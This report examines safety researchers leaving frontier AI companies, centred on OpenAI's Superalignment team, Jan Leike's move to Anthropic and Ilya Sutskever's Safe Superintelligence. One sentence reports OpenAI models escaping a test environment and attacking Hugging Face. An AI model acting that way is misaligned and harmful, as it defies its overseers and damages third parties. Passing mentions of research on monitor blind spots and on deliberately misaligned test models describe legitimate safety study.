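# Safety researchers who leave frontier AI companies to continue work that lost support there

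## How safety research loses support inside an AI company

A frontier AI company, or frontier lab, trains AI models that are among the most capable in the world. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These companies also employ researchers who try to make the models safe. Many of them work within a safety agenda, meaning a sustained line of research on one approach to AI safety. For example, researchers might look for ways to supervise an AI system on tasks that people cannot easily judge, or try to detect a model's hidden aims by studying its internal workings.

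Safety research agendas depend on resources that the company owns. Management can deny an agenda the computing power, staff or standing it needs, or dissolve its team, while the company still describes safety as a priority. An agenda treated this way is "deprioritized". Some researchers whose work lost support have taken it to a rival company, a new company, a nonprofit or a government institute. Others have stayed and continued it under a different manager. How well the research survives either choice depends a good deal on the resources it needed.

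### What the work needs

Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, is the resource that researchers have complained about most publicly. Most of it comes from specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs), which safety researchers compete for with everyone else in the company. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a lab that divides its compute among safety research, capability research (which makes the models stronger) and paying customers. In this model, any extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two.

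A company's total spending on safety is a poor guide to how much support any one research agenda gets. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring added about 20% compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That is a large commitment, but monitoring checks the behaviour of models the company already has and does not provide researchers with chips for experiments on how to control later ones.

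A safety team can lose compute without anyone announcing a cut. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for the business magazine Fortune, that OpenAI managers reassessed compute budgets every quarter. A researcher with a new project between budget meetings had to ask for additional "flex" capacity. If managers repeatedly refuse such requests, the team keeps its name and its people but runs fewer or smaller experiments.

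A safety team can lose staff without any dismissals, since a manager can leave vacancies unfilled or move people to work on the next launch. Its access to unreleased models depends on internal permissions, which the company can narrow at any time. Its power to delay a release or attach conditions to it can shrink while the formal procedure stays the same. Sources told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, then its newest model, before the launch. A test that short may still catch obvious faults, but it leaves hardly any time for a finding that takes weeks to confirm.

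### The Superalignment pledge

The best-documented case of an agenda losing support is that of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company announced on July 5, 2023. The team's task was to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who headed alignment, the work of getting AI systems to follow human intent. Most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team joined them, according to a tweet by Leike reported in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

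OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), set a four-year deadline. The team planned to build an "automated alignment researcher", an AI system of roughly human ability that could do alignment research, and then run it on vast amounts of compute. To build it, the team needed a way to train models on tasks that people find hard to evaluate, using AI systems to help judge other AI systems. It also needed automated searches for problematic behaviour and for problematic structures inside the model. The team would test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether its techniques caught them. Almost every step involved training or running large models.

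OpenAI therefore pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike said at the time that this was "not a small amount", but the wording was looser than it sounded. The 20% applied only to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company later tripled its supply, it could keep the promise with less than 7% of the new total. The pledge also didn't specify a yearly schedule. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet", but it dedicated the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and expected many other teams to contribute, so work elsewhere in the company could arguably count.

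About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20%. They said it drew a far smaller amount from the ordinary quarterly budget, and that senior managers routinely rejected its requests for flex compute. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. The sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances, but they agreed on the central point, and Leike had said much the same under his own name.

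OpenAI's promise set no timetable for delivering the compute within the four years, which run until July 2027, so on the loosest reading OpenAI had not yet broken it by May 2024. With the team gone, outsiders have no obvious way to tell whether the compute was ever used for safety research. Compute may also be worth less if it arrives late. In the baseline version of Gan's model, safety compute that comes out of the customers' share arrives early in the period, and this schedule lowers an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, though the percentages depend on Gan's assumptions.

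Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five of them backed Leike's account and said that access worsened after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever had voted for the firing. He lost his board seat and never returned to work at the company, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments over its compute allocation. Another source said that the shortage had existed from the start. The agenda depended on Sutskever's influence if the five are right, but if the shortage was always there, even his influence had not been enough.

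The team published a substantial result in December 2023, a paper on what it called weak-to-strong generalization. The researchers trained a stronger model on labels produced by a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. But the team's more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of compute, according to one of Kahn's sources.

Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024. Leike followed within days and soon joined Anthropic. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. He added that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people who remained that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

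OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help reach its safety goals, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). The company said this had begun some weeks earlier. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said safety work should involve rigorous testing, a tight feedback loop and learning from experience. Kahn took this to mean more emphasis on testing models under development and less on methods for future, more powerful ones. If so, OpenAI was changing its research priorities as well as its structure, because the agenda was about methods for future models.

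Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that critics saw a dedicated team as the best way to secure resources and a seat where decisions are made. It also noted that Google and Meta had dispersed safety and responsibility teams. Superalignment fits the critics' view poorly, because it could not get the chips even though it was a dedicated team with a famous co-leader and a public pledge.

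Some of the work continued after the dissolution. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI in April 2024, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that some former members had moved to teams where they could pursue similar projects. He also estimated that of about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most valuable work), only about 16 were left by August. He described this as uncoordinated, with "people sort of individually giving up". The figures are one former employee's estimate, which OpenAI did not dispute in its reply. The company said it was proud of its record on safety.

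### Later reorganizations at OpenAI

OpenAI broke up or merged several more safety groups over the next two years, and the circumstances differed from case to case.

OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. The team had worked on how prepared OpenAI and the wider world were for highly capable AI, and its leader, Miles Brundage, chose to resign. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that limits on publishing had become too much for him, that he wanted to be independent of the industry, and that he felt he had done much of what he set out to do. The economists on his team moved to OpenAI's new chief economist, other staff joined various teams, and he helped to transfer some projects to a new group called Mission Alignment. Brundage wrote warmly of the company but said that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. Obsolete's *End of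 an Era* treated his exit as a further sign that the old OpenAI was dead.

OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in early 2026, after 16 months, and moved its seven employees elsewhere, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that February. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". OpenAI called this a "routine reorganisation", according to Panda's *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (2026). Critics count the team among the lost safety teams, and some accounts describe it as the successor to Superalignment. That description seems inaccurate, because Platformer says the team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, which is quite different from technical research on controlling superhuman systems.

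In the broader merger of July 2026, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who took the new title of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Chen said, with some justification, that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* replied that a safety team inside the research organisation has less independence, and less leverage to block a product, than one that reports separately. In a memo quoted by the commentator aidatumpoint in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, Chen also acknowledged that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals. At that pace, safety staff may spend most of their time on the next launch,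 whoever they report to.

OpenAI may also have disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that it did so at the end of July 2026, weeks after OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) pointed out in a correction that both sides agree that senior people within existing teams each hold part of the work. They disagree about whether that still amounts to a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness, stayed at OpenAI to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

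### Reasons for leaving

Accounts of a "safety exodus" tend to mix departures that have little in common. This report is strictly about those in which the researcher's agenda lost support, as Leike's did, because only they raise the question of whether moving a particular line of work can rescue it.

Other people leave in protest at how the company behaves, whatever the state of their own projects. David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and left after three and a half years. In an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026, he argued that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and should be run more like nuclear power plants, with backup systems to contain human error. He objected to the culture and the rush from launch to launch, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), so continuing his own work elsewhere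 would not resolve his objection.

Some people leave because they get a better offer. OpenAI hired Scandinaro away from Anthropic in February 2026 to run Preparedness, and at least seven OpenAI researchers went to Meta in 2025. Such a move may help or hurt a safety agenda, but it doesn't necessarily mean the researcher's old employer neglected that agenda.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", and defended the decision after the three accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The three also said their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). If they are right, researchers whose work is losing support may become less willing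 to argue for it internally.

The cases can be roughly sorted by whether the researcher would have stayed if the company had granted the compute, staff and standing they wanted. Leike probably would have, though his complaint about safety culture makes this less certain. Kokotajlo had lost trust in OpenAI's leadership, and more compute would hardly have restored it. Brundage wanted a kind of independence that no AI company can give an employee. Most people have several motives, and their public statements are an imperfect guide to them, particularly before mid-2024, when OpenAI's exit agreements still tied former employees' equity to not criticising the company.

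### What a researcher can carry

Portability is the degree to which work can continue at the same quality after a change of employer. A researcher who leaves can take published ideas, skill and reputation, and colleagues may resign and come too. Several of Leike's colleagues left OpenAI in the months after he did, including Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu and the co-founder John Schulman.

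When safety researchers leave, the company keeps its compute, internal code, experiment logs and unpublished results. It also keeps the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Researchers can rewrite code in time, but they cannot reconstruct a frontier model's weights from memory, and they need the weights to run the model, study its internals or alter it.

Some parts of Superalignment's plan are easier to continue outside OpenAI than others. The weak-to-strong method is public, and a researcher with two models of different strength can try it anywhere. Searching for problematic structures inside a model requires its weights, and the results are most informative about frontier systems when the model is one. Deliberately training misaligned models requires weights and a lot of compute. The automated alignment researcher is the hardest part to continue elsewhere, because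 OpenAI planned to run it at enormous scale once it worked.

Policy research is easier to continue after leaving a company. Brundage expected to lose some inside information about the state of the art, but thought enough was public to make his case. He also thought policy research was more likely than technical safety and security work to be done better outside a company. His reasoning may not apply to researchers whose experiments need a frontier model.

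What researchers can take with them when they leave also depends on what the company let them publish. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and growing influence of the communications and lobbying staff over what was fit to release. Brundage thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry, and had helped write OpenAI's, but found that they had come to exclude topics he cared about. When a company holds back a paper, a researcher bound by confidentiality may have to establish the finding again from scratch, with whatever models the next employer can provide.

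## The case for moving to another frontier company

Some safety research needs the most capable models, and only the companies that build them can give researchers full access. If one company stops supporting the work, an obvious option is to take it to another frontier company whose leaders want it. Jan Leike did this in May 2024, when he left OpenAI for Anthropic, which other former OpenAI staff had started three years earlier.

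### Why the work might need a frontier company

Leike's field includes scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. Small models are often little use for this research because they cannot do such tasks. Methods for catching deception are also difficult to test on a model too weak to deceive anyone. New problems can appear as models improve, so a researcher who works only with older models may miss them.

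Employees of a frontier company can study a model before its release, retrain it and examine its weights. If they find a method that works, the company can use it on the next model it trains. An outsider who finds the same method has to publish it and hope that a company adopts it.

All of this was also true of OpenAI, and it did not save the Superalignment team. So the case for switching companies also depends on what the new company's leaders want. In a November 2024 interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that it is "incredibly unproductive" to argue with someone else's vision, and that people who disagree with their company's leaders should leave with colleagues they trust and carry out their own (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). His co-founder Jack Clark told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that before they left OpenAI, their group spent half its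 time trying to convince other people of its views and the other half working (Kantrowitz, *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

The argument assumes that a researcher can judge from outside what another company's leaders want, and that those leaders will keep wanting it. The researcher would not own the compute at the new company either.

### The founding of Anthropic

Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 with his sister Daniela, Clark, the researcher Chris Olah and others. The Wall Street Journal, in an investigation republished by To Vima, reported that nearly a dozen people left with the two siblings. They started Anthropic in early 2021. According to Kantrowitz, they planned to build leading language models, adopt safe practices that would pressure other companies to follow, and publish most of what they learned apart from the models' core technical details.

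The founders had led some of OpenAI's most important research. Amodei was its vice president of research for about his last two years there. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he and his collaborators had driven the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. He also listed several lines of safety research:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers;
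- debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge;
- amplification, in which people use AI assistance to supervise tasks they could not judge alone;
- interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

Debate and amplification are early forms of scalable oversight, so some of Leike's later work at OpenAI grew out of research involving Anthropic's founders. Amodei was describing his own achievements, and credit for OpenAI's early models is contentious. He did acknowledge the influence of Ilya Sutskever and of Alec Radford, who built the first GPT model.

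OpenAI gave Amodei's GPT-3 project 50–60% of the company's compute, according to Kantrowitz. But Amodei had no comparable say over when OpenAI released its models, how it deployed them, whom it hired and fired, or how it presented itself to the public. He said these "are not things that you control just by training the models".

### Conflicting accounts of the split

The usual press account is that Anthropic's founders objected to OpenAI becoming more commercial. The researcher Andy Matuschak's notes, *Anthropic AI*, quote an early report that attributed the split to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. The report was based on two people familiar with the split. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former head of super AI alignment Jan Leike joins Anthropic* describes the founders as a breakaway group that objected to the more commercial focus after that deal.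 Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, says they left over concerns that OpenAI was putting commercialisation ahead of safety.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei called it "misinformation" that his group left because it disliked the Microsoft deal or commercialisation, and pointed out that he had worked on commercialising GPT-3 himself. He did say that there had been a lot of discussion about exactly how to do the deal. He said he left because he wanted an organisation that was cautious and honest, and in which safety was more than something "we say because it helps with recruiting". In 2025 he told Kantrowitz that a company's leaders have to be trustworthy and sincere, or their employees are "just contributing to something bad". In June 2026 he asked why anyone would argue with a person whose vision they don't share and whom they don't trust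 (Business Today (2026)).

The Journal's investigation also describes a long struggle over power and credit. In 2018 Amodei agreed to stay at OpenAI on condition that two of its founders, Greg Brockman and Sutskever, would not be in charge. He then learned that Sam Altman had told both men they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. Amodei later fought to keep Brockman off the language model project and felt that Altman underplayed his role. When Altman came to his house in late 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman, as To Vima recounts.

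The founders mainly wanted control over how a company was run, and they left because they did not trust the people in control. None of these accounts describes managers refusing compute or staff to a safety project, and the founders' agenda was not deprioritized the way Leike's was four years later.

Safety could have been a real reason for Amodei to leave OpenAI, since decisions about when and how to release a model are safety decisions, and he could not make them there. In his last weeks at the company he wrote a memo that distinguished "market" companies, which hope to improve the world by selling products, from "public-good" companies, which do safety research and address the wider dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. According to Kantrowitz, some people at OpenAI saw his concern with safety as a way to take control of the company.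 He may have been concerned about safety and also wanted control, since someone who thinks a technology is dangerous has a reason to want control over it.

The founding of Anthropic is weak evidence that moving to another company can revive neglected research. It does show that a group can leave a frontier company and build another, at least if its members know how to train leading models and can convince investors that they do. Most safety researchers don't meet both conditions.

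### Leike's move to Anthropic

Leike fits the argument much better. He had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world for his research, and he left after a long disagreement with its leaders about priorities, as Quartz reported. On May 28, 2024, less than two weeks after leaving, he announced that he was joining Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission". He named three topics for his new team:

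- scalable oversight;
- weak-to-strong generalization, the method his OpenAI team had published the previous December;
- automated alignment research.

Lazzaro thought the job sounded almost identical to his old one. The list leaves out one important part of the Superalignment plan, the search for problematic structures inside a model. Anthropic already had other people working on that problem and had published a paper on the inner workings of language models the week before.

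According to Data Phoenix, Leike was to report to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and the company expected its existing scalable oversight researchers to report to Leike as his team took shape. This probably made the move easier, because Anthropic already employed people who worked on his main topic. He did not have to persuade the company that the topic mattered or hire a team from scratch.

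Anthropic does not appear to have published a list of the former Superalignment staff who joined Leike's team.

John Schulman's move from OpenAI to Anthropic later in 2024 is better documented, but he said that he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research, and that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area" (Fortune (2025)). Leike had said nearly the opposite three months earlier. OpenAI's leaders may have supported some kinds of alignment research and given too little support to others, or Schulman may have wanted to leave on good terms. By February 2025 he had also left Anthropic and joined a startup run by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

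Leike's team took on more subjects over time, including robustness to jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training. In January 2026 Andrea Vallone left OpenAI to work under him. The Decoder reported that she had led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental health problems. Her subject is much closer to the behaviour of a product people already use than to supervising superhuman AI.

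By late 2026, Anthropic described a very broad remit for its alignment team. The team works to understand the risks of AI models and to keep future ones "helpful, honest, and harmless", and it designs the persona of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant (Anthropic's *Alignment*). Some members develop training methods and data for Claude, while others test models and work on overseeing them. The team's 2026 publications on the *Alignment Science Blog* include a set of transcripts that exploit blind spots in AI monitors, and a method for confining dangerous knowledge to parts of a model that its developer can switch off. The team still works on automated alignment research, the most ambitious of the three topics Leike brought with him.

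Leike may no longer lead this work. On May 8, 2026, he wrote that he was starting a new research project at Anthropic, and that alignment was only one of many things needed for AGI to go well (traeai). In September, Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, named Evan Hubinger as Anthropic's head of alignment science. It is unclear from these sources whether Hubinger took over Leike's team or ran a separate one. Either way, Anthropic was still pursuing the agenda two and a half years after Leike arrived, whereas OpenAI had disbanded his earlier team within a year.

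### The risk of creating another competitor

The main objection to this route is that a safety-minded company becomes another competitor and speeds up the race it was worried about. To do safety research on frontier models, the company needs a frontier model, which costs billions of dollars. The investors and customers who provide that money expect the company to keep up with its rivals. The added competition pushes those rivals to move faster, which leaves everyone less time to work on safety.

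Anthropic has become a competitor. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google and one of Anthropic's first investors, told Kantrowitz that Amodei had promised him "a very small company". In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which it said outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4, and in May the Amodeis called the largest Claude 3 model the most capable "available anywhere in the world", according to Quartz. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion that July. By May 2026 investors were reportedly discussing a valuation close to $1 trillion, and Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, had joined the team that does the first and largest stage of training (Fortune (2026)). In October 2026 the company filed to sell shares to the public.

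In his open letter *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until the late summer of 2026, describes how the company's strategy changed. He writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. Zarkesh joined after the early period, so he cannot have witnessed all of this, but the public events fit his description. Anthropic has called its model the best in the world, which goes beyond staying near the frontier.

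The safety reputation that attracts safety researchers also attracts people who then make models more capable. Zarkesh joined Anthropic largely because he believed its people understood the risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. He first trained models to operate computers and later led a research infrastructure team. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, had also worked outside safety, on the first stage of training.

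It is much less certain that Anthropic sped up the race as a whole. OpenAI set off the rush into consumer products when it released ChatGPT in late 2022, Anthropic's second year, while Anthropic chose to sell mainly to businesses. Google and OpenAI had the money and staff to compete with each other without Anthropic. If Amodei's group had stayed at OpenAI, the people who built GPT-3 would presumably have kept building its successors there. Nobody knows how fast the other companies would have moved without Anthropic, so any acceleration can't be measured. Still, Anthropic gave customers more leading models to choose from, which very likely put some pressure on its rivals to release theirs sooner.

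### The "race to the top"

Anthropic's reply is that a leading company can raise the standards of the others. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and described it on the Lex Fridman Podcast. In his account, a company adopts a good practice while staying competitive, and customers, the public and potential employees come to prefer that company. Other companies then copy the practice to avoid losing out. Once all of them have copied it, Amodei says, it no longer matters which of them wins. He thinks this changes a rival's behaviour far more than arguing with its leaders from the inside.

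The reply requires Anthropic to be near the front, because rivals have little reason to copy a failing company. The success that worries critics is therefore part of how Anthropic would influence its rivals.

Anthropic's best example is its responsible scaling policy, published in September 2023, which ties the development of stronger models to specific safeguards. Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Amodei says people at other companies used Anthropic's policy to push for similar ones. The timing fits, but governments were also asking for such policies in those months, so Anthropic may not deserve all the credit.

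Copying a document is easy, however, and companies can withdraw promises that become hard to keep. By September 2026 Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt developing its models if it could not control their risks (The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026)). This was the kind of commitment that a rival would have found hardest to copy. Other companies have little reason to adopt it once the company that is supposed to set the standard has dropped it.

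Rivals have also declined to follow Anthropic's lead. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful models. According to Amodei, Anthropic was the only AI company to respond positively in any detail, while Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft mostly opposed it firmly. The chipmaker Nvidia later accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect Anthropic from competition, and said this was not a race to the top.

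An OpenAI spokesperson told Kantrowitz in 2025 that the company's decisions on partnerships, model releases and funding had become standard across the industry, "including at Anthropic". OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but it has a point about funding. Anthropic took $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google, so it too came to depend on large technology companies for money.

Amodei also expects companies to compete for staff by behaving well, which suggests that losing respected safety researchers should lead a company to treat the remaining ones better. After Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team within days and broke up two more groups over the next two years. The departures may have had effects that outsiders cannot see, but they did not lead OpenAI to restore its dedicated long-term safety teams.

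In September 2026 several chief executives of frontier companies called for a slowdown, but this is weak evidence that the companies share a standard. The calls came during a surge of public concern that followed Coxon's resignation, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at about the same time (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, in *AISN #81*).

Some people inside AI companies also argue that a responsible company should reach very powerful AI first because no rival would be as careful (Fortune (2026)). This is hard to reconcile with the race to the top, in which it isn't supposed to matter who wins. Amodei has called it an "outrageous lie" that he thinks only Anthropic can build AI safely, but someone can believe that Anthropic is merely more careful than its rivals and still want it to stay ahead. Zarkesh argues that this belief makes it easier to justify compromises on safety, and that the bar for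 any decision that might put Anthropic behind became disturbingly high. The belief would be easier to defend if Anthropic knew how to make very powerful AI safe. Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

The objection about competition counts more against founding a company than against joining one. When Leike arrived, Anthropic already had a leading model and a $4 billion investment from Amazon, and it would have kept competing without him. His arrival did strengthen its reputation for safety, which helps it hire people for all kinds of work. A safety researcher might reasonably accept that effect if the research gains enough from the move. Even someone sympathetic to Anthropic could doubt that the move is worthwhile, since a company can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short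 of what the problem requires, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

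## The case for a research company without products

Anthropic pays for its research by selling access to its models, so a safety researcher who moves there still works at a company that has to serve customers, launch products and compete. Ilya Sutskever, who had led the Superalignment team with Leike, wanted a company without customers. In June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI, he and two co-founders started Safe Superintelligence (SSI). They planned to fund it with investors' money and sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people.

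### The founding argument

Sutskever announced SSI on June 19, 2024. His co-founders were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). In its founding statement, SSI called itself a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" and said its business model would insulate safety, security and progress from "short-term commercial pressures".

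This answers nearly every point of Leike's complaint about OpenAI. Superalignment had to compete for chips with products that millions of people used. SSI has no users and no launch date, so no manager can refuse a safety experiment to serve users or meet a deadline. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever described the market as a "rat race" that forces companies into difficult trade-offs, and said it was nice to stay out of it until the research was ready.

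But capability research also competes with safety research for compute, just as customers do. It does so in Gan's economic model of a lab, and SSI does plenty of it. SSI's founding statement commits it to advancing capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". The statement includes no measure of whether safety is ahead and no commitment to slow down if it isn't.

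Sutskever's position may protect the work more than the lack of products does. At OpenAI he could argue for compute, but other people allocated it. He has been SSI's chief executive since mid-2025, and the technical team reports to him. That protects the research from unsympathetic managers but makes it depend on one person's judgement. If Sutskever postponed safety experiments for a year, few people could overrule him.

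### Money, chips and staff

When SSI launched, The Information pointed out that a company without revenue would need "serious outside capital". In September 2024 SSI announced that it had raised $1 billion from investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, according to its *Updates* (2025). *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), an analysis by the forecasting firm FutureSearch, puts the company's valuation in that round at $5 billion. In April 2025 SSI raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, although it still had no product to sell.

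SSI relied on Google's chips for its research in this period. Google was also an investor, as was the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Calcalist.

Three billion dollars is not much by the standards of frontier companies. Patel told Sutskever that OpenAI, by public estimates, was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that the gap in research compute was smaller than the gap in total funding. Other companies spend much of their money on running models for customers, on engineers and sales staff, and on product features, and they split the rest among many projects. He also argued that new ideas don't need the largest computers. AlexNet, the image recognition network he helped create in 2012, was trained on two GPUs. No experiment in the original paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 GPUs.

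These examples support his claim that a small company can show that a new way of training works. Patel noted, though, that people were convinced by the transformer only as others tested it with more and more compute. The examples are also weak evidence that a small company can do safety research that needs highly capable models, since building one may take far more than 64 chips.

Nvidia and SSI announced a partnership on July 27, 2026, that included a new investment by Nvidia and access to its latest chips, called Vera Rubin. SSI wrote on X that the money would "10x our compute in the next 12 months" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). The companies did not disclose the sum, but Bloomberg reported $5 billion, according to Verdict. If that is right, SSI has raised about $8 billion in total. SSI has not said how much compute it started with, so outsiders can't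 calculate how much it would have after a tenfold increase. FutureSearch's median forecast is that SSI will have 0.25 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2028.

Some of Nvidia's money will probably return to Nvidia. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that SSI would repay the investment by buying processors. So the largest reported investment in SSI came from a company with its own reasons to want more AI computing, although the chips are just as useful to SSI's researchers.

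SSI employs about 50 people in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, roughly twice as many as remained on the Superalignment team when OpenAI disbanded it, but nobody outside SSI knows how many of them work on safety.

The company has lost one founder. Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025, and Sutskever refused. Gross, then chief executive, left on June 29 and joined Meta. Patel asked whether Gross would have left if SSI had been making breakthroughs. Sutskever answered that Gross had "in some sense said yes" to Meta's offer, had gained a lot of cash from it, and was the only person from SSI to go. His departure is weak evidence about the research, since someone might leave even a company that was doing well for such an offer. Sutskever's refusal is more informative, because a sale would have put the research inside a large company with products, the arrangement he had founded SSI to avoid.

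### Second thoughts about releasing nothing

In 2024 Sutskever said that SSI would not build products on the way to superintelligence, as GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* reported. But he answered "Maybe" in November 2025 when Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence.

He gave two reasons why the plan might change. First, superintelligence might take a long time, which would make holding everything back impractical. He expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. Second, he had come to think that the public, governments and AI companies themselves need to see powerful AI before they will take it seriously, because a working system is harder to dismiss than an essay about future AI. "You've got to be showing the thing," he told Patel. He expected companies to become "much more paranoid" about safety once their models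 feel powerful to the people building them.

Patel raised a stronger objection to working in isolation. He argued that aeroplanes and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, found faults and corrected them, and he saw no reason why superintelligence should be different. Sutskever replied that even under the original plan he would have released the system gradually. This only partly meets the objection, because the straight shot still excludes a series of weaker products along the way, so the first system outsiders could test would already be extremely powerful.

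Sutskever's idea of superintelligence makes isolation harder still. He compares such a system to a very bright 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor, and he expects deployment to involve a period of trial and error. If the system develops most of its abilities after release, SSI cannot finish its safety research beforehand, because much of what it needs to study will not exist yet.

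### Whether SSI continues the Superalignment agenda

SSI and Superalignment both set out to work on the safety of systems much smarter than people. Sutskever said in 2024 that by "safe" he meant safe in the sense of nuclear safety, not "trust and safety", the internet industry's name for content moderation.

Judging by what Sutskever has said in public, SSI's research looks quite different from Superalignment's. Superalignment assumed that companies would keep building models in roughly the usual way, and looked for ways to supervise and test those models. Sutskever now thinks the usual way will improve for some time and "then peter out", and SSI is looking for a different one.

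The closest overlap is generalization, which is how a model applies what it has learned to new situations. Superalignment studied one case of it in its weak-to-strong experiments. Sutskever raised a broader question with Patel, which was why people learn from far fewer examples than models do and why what they learn is more robust. He suggested that alignment may be difficult for the same reason, since a model's fragile grasp of human values and its fragile ability to act on them could both be cases of unreliable generalization.

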